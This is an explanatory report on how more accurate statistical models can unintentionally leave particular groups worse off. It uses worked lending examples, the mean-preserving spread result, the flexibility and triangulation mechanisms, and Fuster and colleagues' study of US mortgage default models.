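# How more accurate models can leave particular groups worse off without anyone intending it

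## What it means for a better model to leave a group worse off

Banks, insurers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to predict things about people, such as whether a borrower will repay, a patient will survive or a defendant will commit another crime. When they replace a model, it is usually because the new one makes fewer mistakes on average. The new model may still make more mistakes about some of the people it covers, or lead to worse decisions for them, even though nobody who built or chose it wanted that. Research on this problem is part of algorithmic fairness, a field that debates when the use of machine learning algorithms is fair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains. This report compares how the old and new models affect the same group, whereas much of that field compares two groups under one model.

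A *capability gain* is an improvement in a model's average performance, whether from a more flexible method, more data, greater size or further training. For example, a lender might replace a model that is wrong about 20 applicants in 100 with one that is wrong about 12. A *group* is a set of people who share a trait such as race, sex, income or dialect, whether or not the model has data on that trait. Women who apply for car loans are a group even if the application form has no question about sex.

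An *error* is a wrong prediction, as when a model predicts that a borrower will default and she repays. The names for the two kinds of error can confuse, because "positive" refers to whatever the model is built to detect, which here is default. A *false positive* is a borrower who would have repaid but whom the model predicts will default, and who is usually refused a loan as a result. A *false negative* is a borrower whom the model predicts will repay but who defaults. The false positive rate is the share of borrowers who would repay whom the model wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of defaulters it misses.

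Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. *Calibration* means that predicted rates match actual rates. For example, about 10 per cent of the borrowers given a 10 per cent risk of default go on to default. A model can be calibrated for borrowers as a whole but not for a particular group. Suppose it gives 1,000 borrowers a 10 per cent risk, and 81 of the 900 in one group default (9 per cent), along with 19 of the 100 in the other (19 per cent). Exactly 100 of the 1,000 default, so the model looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it understates the smaller group's risk by nine percentage points.

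Calibration within each group is a stricter requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Hedden holds that it is the only statistical criterion fairness requires, because without it the same score would be evidence of different things for different people. Lily Hu replies that no imperfect model can be calibrated for every group a person belongs to. Calibration can also fail because a model lacks information about group membership. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports experiments in which models without access to group membership were miscalibrated for subgroups whenever membership carried information about the outcome that the other inputs did not, while models with access were calibrated.

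### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The old model is wrong about 20 per cent of each group, while the new one is wrong about 10 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B.

| | Group A (900 people) | Group B (100 people) | Everyone (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, old model | 180 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Errors, new model | 90 (10%) | 30 (30%) | 120 (12%) |

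Accuracy rises from 80 to 88 per cent, which most lenders would regard as a large improvement. Group B's error has risen by half.

The rule behind the table is simple. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, write a population as a mixture of groups, each with a weight equal to its share of the whole. The overall error rate is then the weighted sum of the group error rates, and as long as the shares stay the same, so is any change in it:

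change in overall error = (A's share × change in A's error) + (B's share × change in B's error)

In the example this is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (+10), or −9 + 1, a fall of eight points.

With a 90/10 split, each point that A gains lowers the overall error by 0.9 points, and each point that B loses raises it by only 0.1. The overall error therefore falls if B loses less than nine points for each point A gains, and stays the same at exactly nine. With a 99/1 split, the threshold would be 99 points. In the example, A gained ten points, so the new model could have been wrong about every member of B and still have made fewer errors than the old one, 190 against 200.

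When a model's average accuracy improves, its accuracy for a small group can have changed in almost any way, so the group's figures have to be computed separately. This is necessary even with more sophisticated methods. *Multicalibration Boosting*, a 2026 paper on correcting subgroup bias, uses simulated data to illustrate that flexible models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, often have a lower average error than a plain linear model but need not have less bias within subgroups. Such a simulation establishes that average error can be lower without subgroup bias being lower, but not how often this happens.

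A group can face more errors of one kind even when overall accuracy barely changes. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examines reweighting, a technique that gives some training examples more influence than others, across six types of classifier. Overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points in every case. But for a minority group with a higher baseline than the majority, the false negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points, depending on the classifier. For a majority group with a higher baseline, it rose by 1.4 to 2.3 points. Since total errors hardly changed, fewer errors of other kinds must have offset the extra false negatives. That offset doesn't help the people who receive the false negatives, which is a reason to look at false positives and false negatives separately within each group.

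A group's own figure is also an average over the smaller groups inside it. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examined predictions of death among hospital patients, splitting the patients by ethnicity, gender and insurance at once into 30 combinations. The model's rate of catching deaths among Black patients as a whole could hide quite different rates among the combinations within that group. Smaller groups can reveal losses that larger ones hide, but when they are too small, a real loss can't be distinguished from chance. The combinations in this study ranged from 9 to 817 patients, and the median one contained five deaths, so a single extra miss would change its rate by 20 points.

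### Four kinds of loss

The complaint that a better model left a group worse off can mean at least four different things, and they call for different evidence.

The plainest way for a group to be left worse off is for predictions about its members to become less accurate, as happened to group B in the table. In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) built a safeguard against this into a method for correcting existing models. Informally, their "do-no-harm" guarantee is that if the original model had a low error rate on a subgroup that the method's auditing step can identify, the corrected model's error rate on that subgroup cannot be much higher.

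A group's error may also fall, but by less than everyone else's. Suppose the new model had erred on 10 per cent of A and 18 per cent of B. A gap of eight points has opened where there was none, and members of B may reasonably ask why they gained less, but the model still serves them better than the old one did. Telling this apart from a rise in error requires figures for both models, because an 18 per cent error rate for B is an improvement if the old rate was 20 per cent but a decline in accuracy if it was 15. Many studies have figures for only one model. Hashimoto and colleagues, for instance, use the term "representation disparity" for a low overall error that coexists with a high error for some small group, which describes a model at one moment.

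Sometimes a group receives worse outcomes because predictions about it became *more* accurate. Suppose an old model gives each of two borrowers a 10 per cent risk of default. A new model uses more information and correctly puts one at 5 per cent and the other at 15. If the lender refuses anyone above 12 per cent, the second borrower loses the loan; if it prices by risk, she pays more. Yet the new model is more accurate for both borrowers, because expected squared error, a standard measure of how far probabilities fall from what happens, drops by the same small amount for each. Both models are also calibrated. Among 200 such borrowers, half of each type, the old model predicts 20 defaults and the new one predicts 5 plus 15. The old model in effect pooled the two types, so the safer borrower subsidised the riskier one until the new model separated them.

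If members of one group are more often the borrower at 15 per cent than the borrower at 5, that group as a whole does worse. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, studied such shifts in US mortgage data. Reducing the model's errors for the group will not help, because errors are not the cause. It is also harder to decide whether anyone should help than it is when errors rise, because the old terms of the borrower at 15 per cent depended on the lender's ignorance.

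Lastly, a new model may misjudge people whom the old one judged correctly, even if the group's average stays the same. Engineers call these cases negative flips. If the old model is wrong about 20 members of B and the new one is wrong about a different 20, B's error rate has not changed, but 20 people who were judged correctly are now misjudged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an algorithm may be accurate in general and still mischaracterise an individual, who may then say that she has been treated unfairly, however her group fared.

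A model that is only slightly more accurate can newly misjudge many people. Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017), in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, compared two ways of predicting whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. One was COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and the other was a count of prior offences. COMPAS was right about 66 per cent of defendants and the count about 64 per cent, but the two disagreed on 32 per cent of cases. When two yes-or-no predictions disagree, exactly one is right, so COMPAS alone must have been right for roughly 17 per cent of defendants and the count alone for roughly 15 per cent. A court that switched from the count to COMPAS would gain two points of accuracy and newly misjudge about 15 defendants in every 100.

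These reversals were also unevenly distributed. Chouldechova and G'Sell found that, among young men, the false positive rates of Black and white defendants differed greatly under COMPAS but hardly at all under the simple count. Losses that seem scattered among individuals can turn out to fall on a particular group when someone defines the groups more narrowly.

### What "without intent" means

This can happen without anyone intending it. Ordinary training adjusts a model to make its average error on past cases as low as possible. Each case counts equally, so a group with a tenth of the cases has about a tenth of the influence. When different patterns fit the majority and the minority, and the model can learn only one, it learns the majority's pattern because the majority has more cases.

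Morgenstern and Roth (2021), in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, illustrate this with college admissions. Students at well-funded suburban schools can take many advanced science courses, so taking none is a sign of weaker ability. Poor city schools offer few such courses or none, so taking none is very weak evidence about their students' ability. If the college fits one model to everyone and most applicants come from the suburbs, the model will count the lack of these courses against all applicants, and fewer city students will get in, even if talent is equally common in both places.

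A model can leave a group worse off because group membership is not among its inputs. Morgenstern and Roth give a deliberately extreme example in which two thirds of people belong to a majority, one third belong to a minority, and the only feature to predict from is a single yes-or-no one. The outcome always matches the feature in the majority and is always the reverse in the minority. A model that also uses each person's group makes no errors. The best group-blind model, meaning one without the protected trait as an input, follows the feature, so it is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority. Replacing a coin toss with this model would cut the overall error rate from 50% to about 33%, but raise the minority's from 50% to 100%. Real groups are never this opposed, but the example shows that leaving out a trait does not guarantee that a model is harmless.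 This matters because, as Morgenstern and Roth note, the law forbids explicit use of the trait in many settings, including lending and insurance.

A group can end up worse off even if it doesn't start out small. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a service that retrains on data from its remaining users, starting with two groups of equal size and a model about equally accurate for both. Users left in proportion to the errors they encountered. When one group became slightly smaller by chance, the next model fit the other group slightly better, so more of the smaller group left. After 500 rounds, hardly any of that group remained and the error for those few was high, though no one had made a decision about either group.

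"Without intent" here means that no one who built, chose or ran the model aimed at the loss. The loss may still have been foreseeable. A lender that sees group B's figures and uses the model anyway acts without intent in this sense if B's loss is no part of its purpose. The loss may also stem from past unfair treatment. If police stop Black people more often than white people, arrest records will make Black people appear riskier than they are, and a model that learns from those records will reproduce the distortion even if its developers add no bias of their own. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, warn that algorithms can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers in this way. They regard the resulting discrimination as almost always "an unintentional emergent property" of an algorithm's use, and therefore hard to trace or to explain to a court.

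Ordinary prejudice is different. A loan officer who thinks less of a group turns its members down because of who they are. Lenders can also do this covertly, by deliberately using a proxy for group membership. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) give redlining as the standard case, in which financial firms refused to serve mainly African American districts. The firms selected by district because doing so excluded Black customers.

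Prince and Schwarcz argue that a proxy can also arise without anyone intending it. They imagine a life insurer whose software, designed only to predict claims, charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it points to a family history of those cancers. It therefore stands in for genetic information, though the insurer may not know this. African Americans pay more as well, but Prince and Schwarcz would not call membership a proxy for race, because race is not why it predicts claims. They test for a proxy by adding the protected trait to the model and checking whether the suspect variable still predicts the outcome. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if genetic risk were added, but would predict them as well as before if race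 were added instead.

This test is relevant to the difference between new errors and more accurate sorting. An unintentional proxy carries real information about risk, so a firm that competes on price has a reason to keep it. Group B's extra errors in the table don't help the lender, because they lead it to turn away borrowers who would repay, lend to ones who won't, or both. The lender would presumably want to fix these errors if it knew about them and the repair were cheap.

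Outcome figures alone are not enough to establish whether a lender meant to exclude a group. A borrower's ZIP code, the US postal code, predicts repayment partly because it reflects wealth and income, but it also tracks race because of housing segregation. A lender that uses ZIP codes to keep out Black applicants could refuse exactly the same people as a lender whose software selected ZIP codes without being told to. Distinguishing the two requires evidence of how and why the lender chose the variable. Auditors can find the harmed group without that evidence. The audit that Kim and colleagues designed uses a model's predictions and a sample of known outcomes, and it works whether the bias came from too little data or from malice.

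## Why a more accurate default model creates winners and losers

When a lender adopts a more accurate default model, some borrowers' predicted default probabilities rise and others' fall, as with the two borrowers whose predicted risk moved from 10 per cent to 5 and 15. Fuster and colleagues prove that this holds in general before they turn to data on US mortgages. They call borrowers whose predicted probability falls winners and those whose probability rises losers. These labels describe only the prediction, and whether a loser also pays more or is refused a loan depends on how the lender uses the prediction.

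In their set-up, a lender uses some known characteristics of each borrower, x, to predict the outcome y, which is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if not. The lender's technology limits which prediction rules it can use. The old technology might permit only straight lines, so that each extra unit of x changes the predicted risk by the same amount. The new technology permits all the old rules and others, such as curves. With either technology, the lender picks the available rule with the lowest mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome.

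Since the old rules are still available, the best rule in the wider class can't have a higher average error than the best old one. This also holds when a lender keeps using straight-line rules but adds a variable, because it can still give that variable no weight.

### Lemma 1 and its proof

Lemma 1 states that the new predictions are a *mean-preserving spread* of the old ones. Roughly, the average prediction stays where it was while the individual predictions move apart. Let u be the change in a borrower's predicted risk:

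new prediction = old prediction + u

The lemma's content is that u averages zero across all borrowers and is uncorrelated with the old prediction.

The proof treats prediction as a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a flat surface. The nearest spot on the surface is the one where the connecting line meets it at a right angle. Here the point is the actual outcomes, the surface is the class of permitted rules, and the right angle means that the errors of the best rule average zero and are uncorrelated with every permitted rule. If they were correlated with one, the lender could add a small multiple of that rule to its predictions and reduce the error, so the original rule would not have been the best. (This assumes that constants are permitted rules, and that adding or rescaling permitted rules always gives another permitted rule, as it does with straight lines.)

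The old errors, meaning outcomes minus old predictions, therefore average zero and are uncorrelated with the old prediction, which is itself a permitted rule. The new errors have both properties too, because the wider class still contains the old prediction. And u is simply the difference between the two:

u = (y − old prediction) − (y − new prediction) = old error − new error

Subtracting one such quantity from another leaves both properties intact, which completes the proof.

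The variance of the new predictions equals the variance of the old ones plus the variance of u, so predictions become more dispersed. The mean squared error falls by exactly the variance of u, because u belongs to the wider class and is therefore uncorrelated with the new errors. The gain in accuracy thus equals how much people's predictions move, as measured by that variance. If accuracy improves at all, u is not zero for everyone, and since it averages zero, it must be positive for some borrowers and negative for others.

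The term "mean-preserving spread" has a slightly stricter meaning than this. *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970) gave the definition that economists use, which requires the added term to average zero at every value of the original variable. Rothschild and Stiglitz acknowledge that this is stronger than a lack of correlation, the condition stated in earlier versions of their paper before the econometrician Arthur Goldberger pointed out the difference.

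Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have x = 0, 1 and 2. The old model predicts risk with the best-fitting straight line, and the new model gives each borrower's true risk.

| x | Old prediction (best line) | New prediction (true risk) | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 4% | +1 |
| 1 | 9% | 7% | −2 |
| 2 | 15% | 16% | +1 |

The changes average zero and are uncorrelated with the old predictions, as the proof requires. The variance of the predictions rises from 24 to 26 (in squared percentage points). But every borrower whom the old model put at 3 per cent has moved up to 4, so the lowest prediction is now closer to the middle, which cannot happen in a true spread. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that, in general, a higher variance is not enough for a true spread, because some risk-averse people may prefer, of two distributions with the same mean, the one with the higher variance.

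The main conclusion, that there are winners and losers, still holds because it requires only that the average change be zero. The new predictions are also still more spread out, and total error still falls. But gains and losses no longer balance among borrowers with the same old score. In the table, everyone the old model rated safest loses and everyone in the middle wins. Gains and losses would balance if both models' average predictions matched the actual default rate at each old score, but this old model predicts 3 per cent for borrowers who default at a rate of 4 per cent.

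Real models meet the lemma's conditions only approximately. A lender fits its rule to a limited sample and may not find the best one in the class. With some common methods, including logistic regression and random forests, the possible rules do not form the flat surface that the proof needs. Still, if both models predict the correct overall default rate for the same borrowers, the changes in predicted risk average zero, so any change produces both winners and losers.

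### Flexibility

The lemma does not address groups. Fuster and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms that might concentrate the losers in one group. In the first, *flexibility*, group membership has no bearing on risk once the lender knows x. But the old model could not fit the true relationship between x and risk, and the groups have different values of x.

Suppose x is the change in a borrower's income over the past year, on a scale from −2 for a large fall to 2 for a large rise, and that a change in either direction raises the risk of default. The true risk is 5 + 2x² per cent. Borrowers belong to two groups of equal size, the Reds and the Blues. Half the Reds have an x of −1 and half have 1, while half the Blues have −2 and half have 2. Every Red therefore has a true risk of 7 per cent (5 + 2 × 1), and every Blue has a true risk of 13 per cent (5 + 2 × 4).

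The best straight line through these data is flat. Risk is as high at −2 as at 2, so any tilt that improved the fit on one side would worsen it more on the other. The old model therefore predicts a 10 per cent risk of default for everyone. A model that can fit a curve predicts 7 per cent for Reds and 13 per cent for Blues.

Accuracy improves equally for both groups. The old model was off by 3 percentage points for every borrower, and the new one gives each borrower's true risk. Expected squared error falls by 0.0009 per borrower, from 0.0660 to 0.0651 for Reds and from 0.1140 to 0.1131 for Blues. These falls are only about 1 per cent because most of the error is due to chance. Even a perfect estimate of risk doesn't reveal which 7 of 100 Reds will default.

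Prices move much more than that. Take a one-year loan on which the lender recovers nothing after a default, has no other costs and, because of competition, just breaks even. The interest rate R then has to satisfy

(1 − risk of default) × (1 + R) = 1

The break-even interest rate is 11.1 per cent for a 10 per cent risk of default, 7.5 per cent for a 7 per cent risk, and 14.9 per cent for a 13 per cent risk. Blues used to pay the same rate as Reds and now pay about twice as much, after an improvement in accuracy that would look negligible in a technical report. Fuster and colleagues use a more realistic pricing model that allows for partial recovery. It also makes the risk of default depend on the interest rate, so for some borrowers no rate breaks even and the lender rejects them.

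The new model reduced errors for everyone here because it matched the true curve. A model that is more flexible than the old one but still can't match the curve can create new errors. Suppose that equal numbers of borrowers at x = 0, 1 and 2 have true risks of 4, 10 and 7 per cent, and that a lender which used to predict the average, 7 per cent, for everyone switches to a straight line. The best-fitting line predicts 5.5, 7 and 8.5 per cent. Total squared error falls, but the old model was exactly right about the borrowers at x = 2, and the new one overstates their risk by 1.5 percentage points.

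### Triangulation

The other mechanism is *triangulation*. Here group membership does predict default, even among people with the same x, but the lender leaves it out of the model, perhaps because the law requires this. A more flexible model can partly reconstruct group membership from the remaining variables.

Suppose the Reds and Blues have the same values of x as before, but changes in income have no effect on risk. Every Red has a true risk of 7 per cent and every Blue 13 per cent. Perhaps fewer Blues have relatives who could help them through a bad month, and the lender has no data on this. The best straight line is still flat at 10 per cent, because x averages zero in both groups and so has no linear correlation with membership. The curve still predicts 7 per cent for everyone at −1 or 1 and 13 per cent for everyone at −2 or 2. But an extreme x now raises the prediction only because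 it identifies the borrower as Blue.

If Blues simply had higher values of x than Reds, the straight line would reflect the difference too. Triangulation can therefore happen with very simple models, and a wider class adds more ways it can.

The two mechanisms are impossible to tell apart in this example because both produce the same predictions, errors and prices, and the same default rate at each value of x. A million more such loans would not help. Adding group membership to the model, as in Prince and Schwarcz's test for proxies, would not help either. The borrowers with an extreme x are exactly the Blue borrowers, so the model could attribute the extra risk to either characteristic.

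Only borrowers who break the pattern could settle the matter. Suppose there are 100 Reds and 100 Blues, group still determines risk, and 10 of the Reds have an extreme x, five at −2 and five at 2. Among the 110 people with an extreme x, the lender can expect 13 defaults from the 100 Blues and 0.7 from the 10 Reds, a combined rate of about 12.5 per cent. The new model assigns that rate to all 110.

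| Borrowers | True risk | Old prediction | New prediction | Distance from true risk, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 Reds, moderate x | 7% | 10% | 7% | 3 points, then 0 |
| 10 Reds, extreme x | 7% | 10% | 12.5% | 3 points, then 5.5 |
| 100 Blues | 13% | 10% | 12.5% | 3 points, then 0.5 |

Total error, measured as squared distance from true risk, falls by more than four fifths. It falls for Blues and for Reds as a whole, but rises for the ten Reds with unstable incomes. If the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 12 per cent, it now turns away all the Blues and these ten Reds, who are as safe as any other Red. Both groups are worse off, the Blues because their predictions became more accurate and the ten Reds because theirs became less accurate.

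Adding group membership to the model would correct the error for the ten Reds, whose prediction would return to 7 per cent. It would also raise the Blues' prediction slightly, from 12.5 to 13 per cent. Leaving group membership out therefore helps the Blues a little and hurts the Reds who resemble them.

If unstable income really caused default, the same ten Reds would have a true risk of 13 per cent, and raising their predicted risk would be a correction. In practice, a lender couldn't tell which was the case by counting defaults among ten borrowers, because it should expect 0.7 under triangulation and 1.3 under flexibility. With 1,000 such Reds, it should expect 70 or 130, and the answer would be clear. So the lender needs data on group membership and many borrowers who are unusual for their group. Fuster and colleagues use the race recorded in mortgage data to estimate how much each mechanism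 contributes.

### Why theory cannot name the losing group

Blues lost in the flexibility example because the risk curve was convex, with higher risk at both extremes of x. If the curve had been concave, with risk equal to 15 per cent minus 2 points times x squared, Reds would have lost instead. The straight line would still have predicted a 10 per cent risk for everyone, but the new model would have predicted 13 per cent for Reds and 7 per cent for Blues.

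The two groups have the same average x and differ only in how widely their members are spread around it. With the convex curve, a group's average prediction is 5 per cent plus 2 points times the variance of x in that group, which is 1 for Reds and 4 for Blues. With the concave curve, it is 15 per cent minus the same amount. The more varied group therefore loses with the convex curve and gains with the concave one. Real models use many variables, and the curve for any one of them can be convex in some places and concave in others. Fuster and colleagues conclude that the effect on each group depends on the shape of the new function and on how the groups' characteristics are distributed, which can be established only from data.

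Whether a group gains or loses also depends on the lender's cutoff. Suppose half the members of a group have a true risk of 8 per cent and half have a true risk of 22 per cent, but the old model cannot separate them and gives them all 15 per cent. If the lender refuses anyone above 12 per cent, it refuses the whole group. With a new model that separates the two halves, it accepts the safer half and still refuses the riskier half. If the cutoff is 18 per cent instead, the lender accepts everyone under the old model but refuses the riskier half under the new one. The same change in predictions can therefore help a group that was mostly refused and harm one that was mostly accepted.

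*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) argues that uncertainty puts able applicants from groups with lower averages at a disadvantage, which is a reason to expect some gains of the first kind. When a decision maker knows little about individuals, its predictions stay close to the average for people who look similar on paper, so a good applicant from a group with a poor average appears worse than she is. Removing demographic data from the model does not solve this, but better information about individuals can. Lenders' information may also be less reliable for some groups than for others, and *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) studies noise in credit scores.

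The credit card company Capital One built its early business on better information about individual borrowers. According to the appendix to Livshits, MacGee and Tertilt's (2015) study of consumer credit and bankruptcy, two consultants, Richard Fairbank and Nigel Morris, developed the business model in 1988 at Signet, a regional bank in Virginia that spun off Capital One in 1994. They ran many experiments in which they sent people card offers with different terms, and used the results to design products for narrow segments of the market. According to research cited in the appendix, the experiments helped to identify relatively low-risk customers whom other card companies were mispricing, and the company's rates of late payment and written-off debt fell between 1992 and 1996.

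This is good evidence that a lender with better data can find safe borrowers whom its competitors have misjudged. It is weaker evidence about minorities that lenders refused entirely, because the customers in this account had credit but paid the wrong price for it.

A lower predicted risk does not guarantee a lower price either. The break-even calculation assumes that competition makes lenders pass the saving on to borrowers. First Deposit, which used a similar strategy from 1984, looked for customers who were unlikely to default but carried a balance from month to month. It dropped the annual fee and lowered the minimum payment, but raised the interest rate to 22 per cent. Within four years, it had more than 350,000 customers.

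## US mortgages: replacing logistic regression with a random forest

Fuster and colleagues tested their theory on 9.37 million mortgages that US lenders made between 2009 and 2013. They fitted older and newer models for predicting default to the same loans, compared the predictions for each borrower, and simulated the approvals and interest rates that would result.

The abstract of the published article reports that Black and Hispanic borrowers are less likely to gain from machine learning, and that interest rates become more unequal both between groups and within them. The detailed figures come from a March 2020 draft, so the published ones may differ slightly. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2021) repeated the main results in a lecture, *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality*.

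### The loans and the models

US lenders have to report each mortgage applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and income to the government, but those reports don't show what happens to the loan afterwards. Fuster and colleagues linked them to records from the data company Black Knight, which include the borrower's credit score, the interest rate and whether the borrower kept up the payments. The loans were all for less than $1 million, and the original lenders had either kept them or sold them to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages and cover investors' losses if borrowers default.

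A loan counted as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years. Only 0.74 per cent of loans, about 69,000, defaulted.

The older kind of model was logistic regression, the standard tool for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It adds or subtracts an amount for each characteristic of the borrower, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total into a probability. Fuster and colleagues used two versions. In the simpler one, income, credit score and loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the home) have linear effects on the total, so each extra point of credit score changes it by the same amount.

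The other version, the nonlinear logit, divides these three variables into bins. Credit scores fall into bins 20 points wide, and each bin has its own effect on the total. Predicted risk can therefore follow almost any curve as the score rises. But a score of 620 still adds the same amount to the total whether the borrower earns $40,000 or $200,000. If a low score is especially risky when income is also low, this model can't fit that pattern unless someone adds the combination by hand.

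The newer kind of model was a *random forest*, which consists of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether the credit score is below 680. For borrowers below 680, the next might be whether the loan exceeds 90 per cent of the home's value, while for the others it might be about income. At each step, the computer picks the question that best separates defaulters from other borrowers. Each branch ends in a small set of similar loans, and the tree's prediction for a new borrower who lands there is the share of those loans that defaulted. Because later questions depend on earlier answers, trees can fit combinations of characteristics without anyone having to specify them.

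A single tree is unreliable because the few loans at the end of a branch may have defaulted by bad luck. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging the predictions of many trees, 500 in this study. Each tree is grown from a different random sample of the loans, with only a random selection of variables available at each question. Accidental patterns differ from tree to tree, so averaging largely cancels them out and keeps the real patterns that recur across trees.

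The forest's average is good for ranking borrowers but may not be accurate as a probability. Fuster and colleagues therefore added a step, *isotonic regression*, which replaces each raw score with the default rate of loans that had similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose four equally large sets of loans, in order of score, default at rates of 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 and 2 per cent. The second and third rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges those sets and gives both 0.8 per cent. This calibrates the forest for borrowers overall, but not necessarily within each racial group.

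All the models used the same information, including the loan's size, purpose and length, the state, the year and whether there was a second applicant. None of the main versions included race, which US lenders are not allowed to use.

### A small gain in accuracy

Fuster and colleagues fitted the models to 70 per cent of the loans and tested them on the other 30 per cent. They used measures suited to rare outcomes rather than the ordinary accuracy rate, because a model that predicted repayment for everyone would be right about more than 99 per cent of borrowers.

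One of these is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The nonlinear logit scored 0.8537 and the forest 0.8602. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the logit would rank about 854 correctly and the forest about 860.

Another measure, R-squared, is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. It is 0 for a model that gives everyone the average risk and 1 for a model that is always right. The forest's R-squared was 14.3 per cent higher than the nonlinear logit's, but both were very low, so the absolute gain was small. In an earlier round of estimates that Fuster and colleagues include in their slides, R-squared rose from 0.0280 to 0.0323, so the average squared error fell by less than half of one per cent. Most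 of the error remains, as it did for the Reds and Blues, because default depends heavily on chance events after the loan, such as illness or job loss.

The third measure, the precision score, reflects how many of the borrowers a model flags as likely defaulters do default. It rose by 5.1 per cent. The forest's advantage was small, but it was statistically significant when Fuster and colleagues repeated the comparison on random resamples of the test loans. The forest achieved this against a logistic model that could already fit curves.

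### Who gained and who lost

More than half of all borrowers had a lower predicted risk under the random forest than under the nonlinear logit. The average change can still be zero if the increases were larger than the decreases. For example, if 60 borrowers' risk falls by 0.2 percentage points each and 40 borrowers' risk rises by 0.3, the average stays the same.

The share of winners was about ten percentage points higher among White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers than among Black and White Hispanic borrowers, who were about equally likely to win or lose. The gap was larger in the 2018 version of the study. In a summary on the economics site VoxEU, Fuster and his co-authors put the share of winners at about 65 per cent for White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers and about 50 per cent for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

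The share of borrowers who gain from the new model doesn't measure how much they gain. A borrower whose predicted risk falls from 0.50 to 0.49 per cent counts the same as one whose predicted risk is cut in half. Black borrowers were less likely to gain, and the changes in their predicted risk were also spread about twice as widely. The standard deviation of the change was 0.0136 for Black borrowers and 0.0071 for White non-Hispanic borrowers. For Black borrowers, that is 1.36 percentage points, which is large when fewer than 1 in 100 of all borrowers default.

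In their slides, Fuster and colleagues map each model's predicted risk for every combination of income and credit score, holding everything else about the loan fixed. The highest risk marked is 0.5 per cent on the nonlinear logit's map and 1.3 per cent on the forest's, because the forest's predicted risk climbs much more steeply towards the corner where income and credit score are both low. Black and Hispanic borrowers are more concentrated in that corner, so they are more likely to lose when the model changes, even though each map is the same for everyone. The pattern is the convex curve from the Reds and Blues example with a second variable added.

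Fuster and colleagues checked whether the results depended on their choices. They ran the comparison with and without interest rates among the inputs, removed the credit score, left out loans with unknown entries, and restricted the data to loans from 2009 to 2011 or to fully documented loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had bought. They also gave the logistic model more combinations of variables, a demanding test because combinations are much of what the forest adds. Replacing the forest with XGBoost, a method that builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, gave similar results. The gap between the groups shrank in some of these checks, as it had between versions of the study, so ten points is only a rough estimate.

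Fuster and colleagues report accuracy for all borrowers together, not for each race, so their results don't show that the forest made more errors about Black or Hispanic borrowers, though some later papers cite the study as if they did. The minority borrowers who lost could be like the Blues, whose predictions became more accurate, or like the ten Reds with unstable incomes, whose predictions became less accurate. The test data include both race and repayment, so one could find out by computing each model's squared error and calibration separately for each group.

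### How much comes from reconstructing race

The forest was never given race, but it could have partly inferred it from the permitted variables. Fuster and colleagues tested this by training each kind of model to predict whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic, using the same variables that had predicted default. The forest did better than the nonlinear logit, though neither came close to identifying race reliably. R-squared was 31 per cent higher for the forest, at 0.0813 against 0.0622, but AUC improved much less, from 0.7485 to 0.7527.

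The forest could identify race, but its default predictions may not have relied on it. Real groups overlap, so data can partly separate triangulation from flexibility, which no amount of data could do for the Reds and Blues. Fuster and colleagues started with the nonlinear logit without race and ended with the forest with race. They added race and switched to the forest in both orders, and measured how much of the total gain in accuracy came from each change.

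When race is added first, the logistic model includes it directly, both on its own and in combination with other variables. Triangulation can at best reveal a borrower's race, so the gain from adding race is a rough ceiling on what triangulation could contribute. When the forest comes first, its share of the gain is a rough ceiling on what flexibility contributes, because the forest may also have done some triangulation.

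| Measure of accuracy | Race added first: share of gain from race | Race added first: share from forest | Forest first: share from forest | Forest first: share from race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 8% | 92% | 93% | 7% |
| AUC | 8% | 92% | 90% | 10% |
| Precision score | 31% | 69% | 94% | 6% |

For R-squared and AUC, the forest accounts for about nine tenths of the gain whether race is added before or after it. The split is less clear for the precision score, where race accounts for 31 per cent of the improvement if it is added first. Of those 31 points, 22 come from race in combination with other variables. The precision score depends mainly on the borrowers with the highest predicted risk, so race may carry more information about them than about other borrowers.

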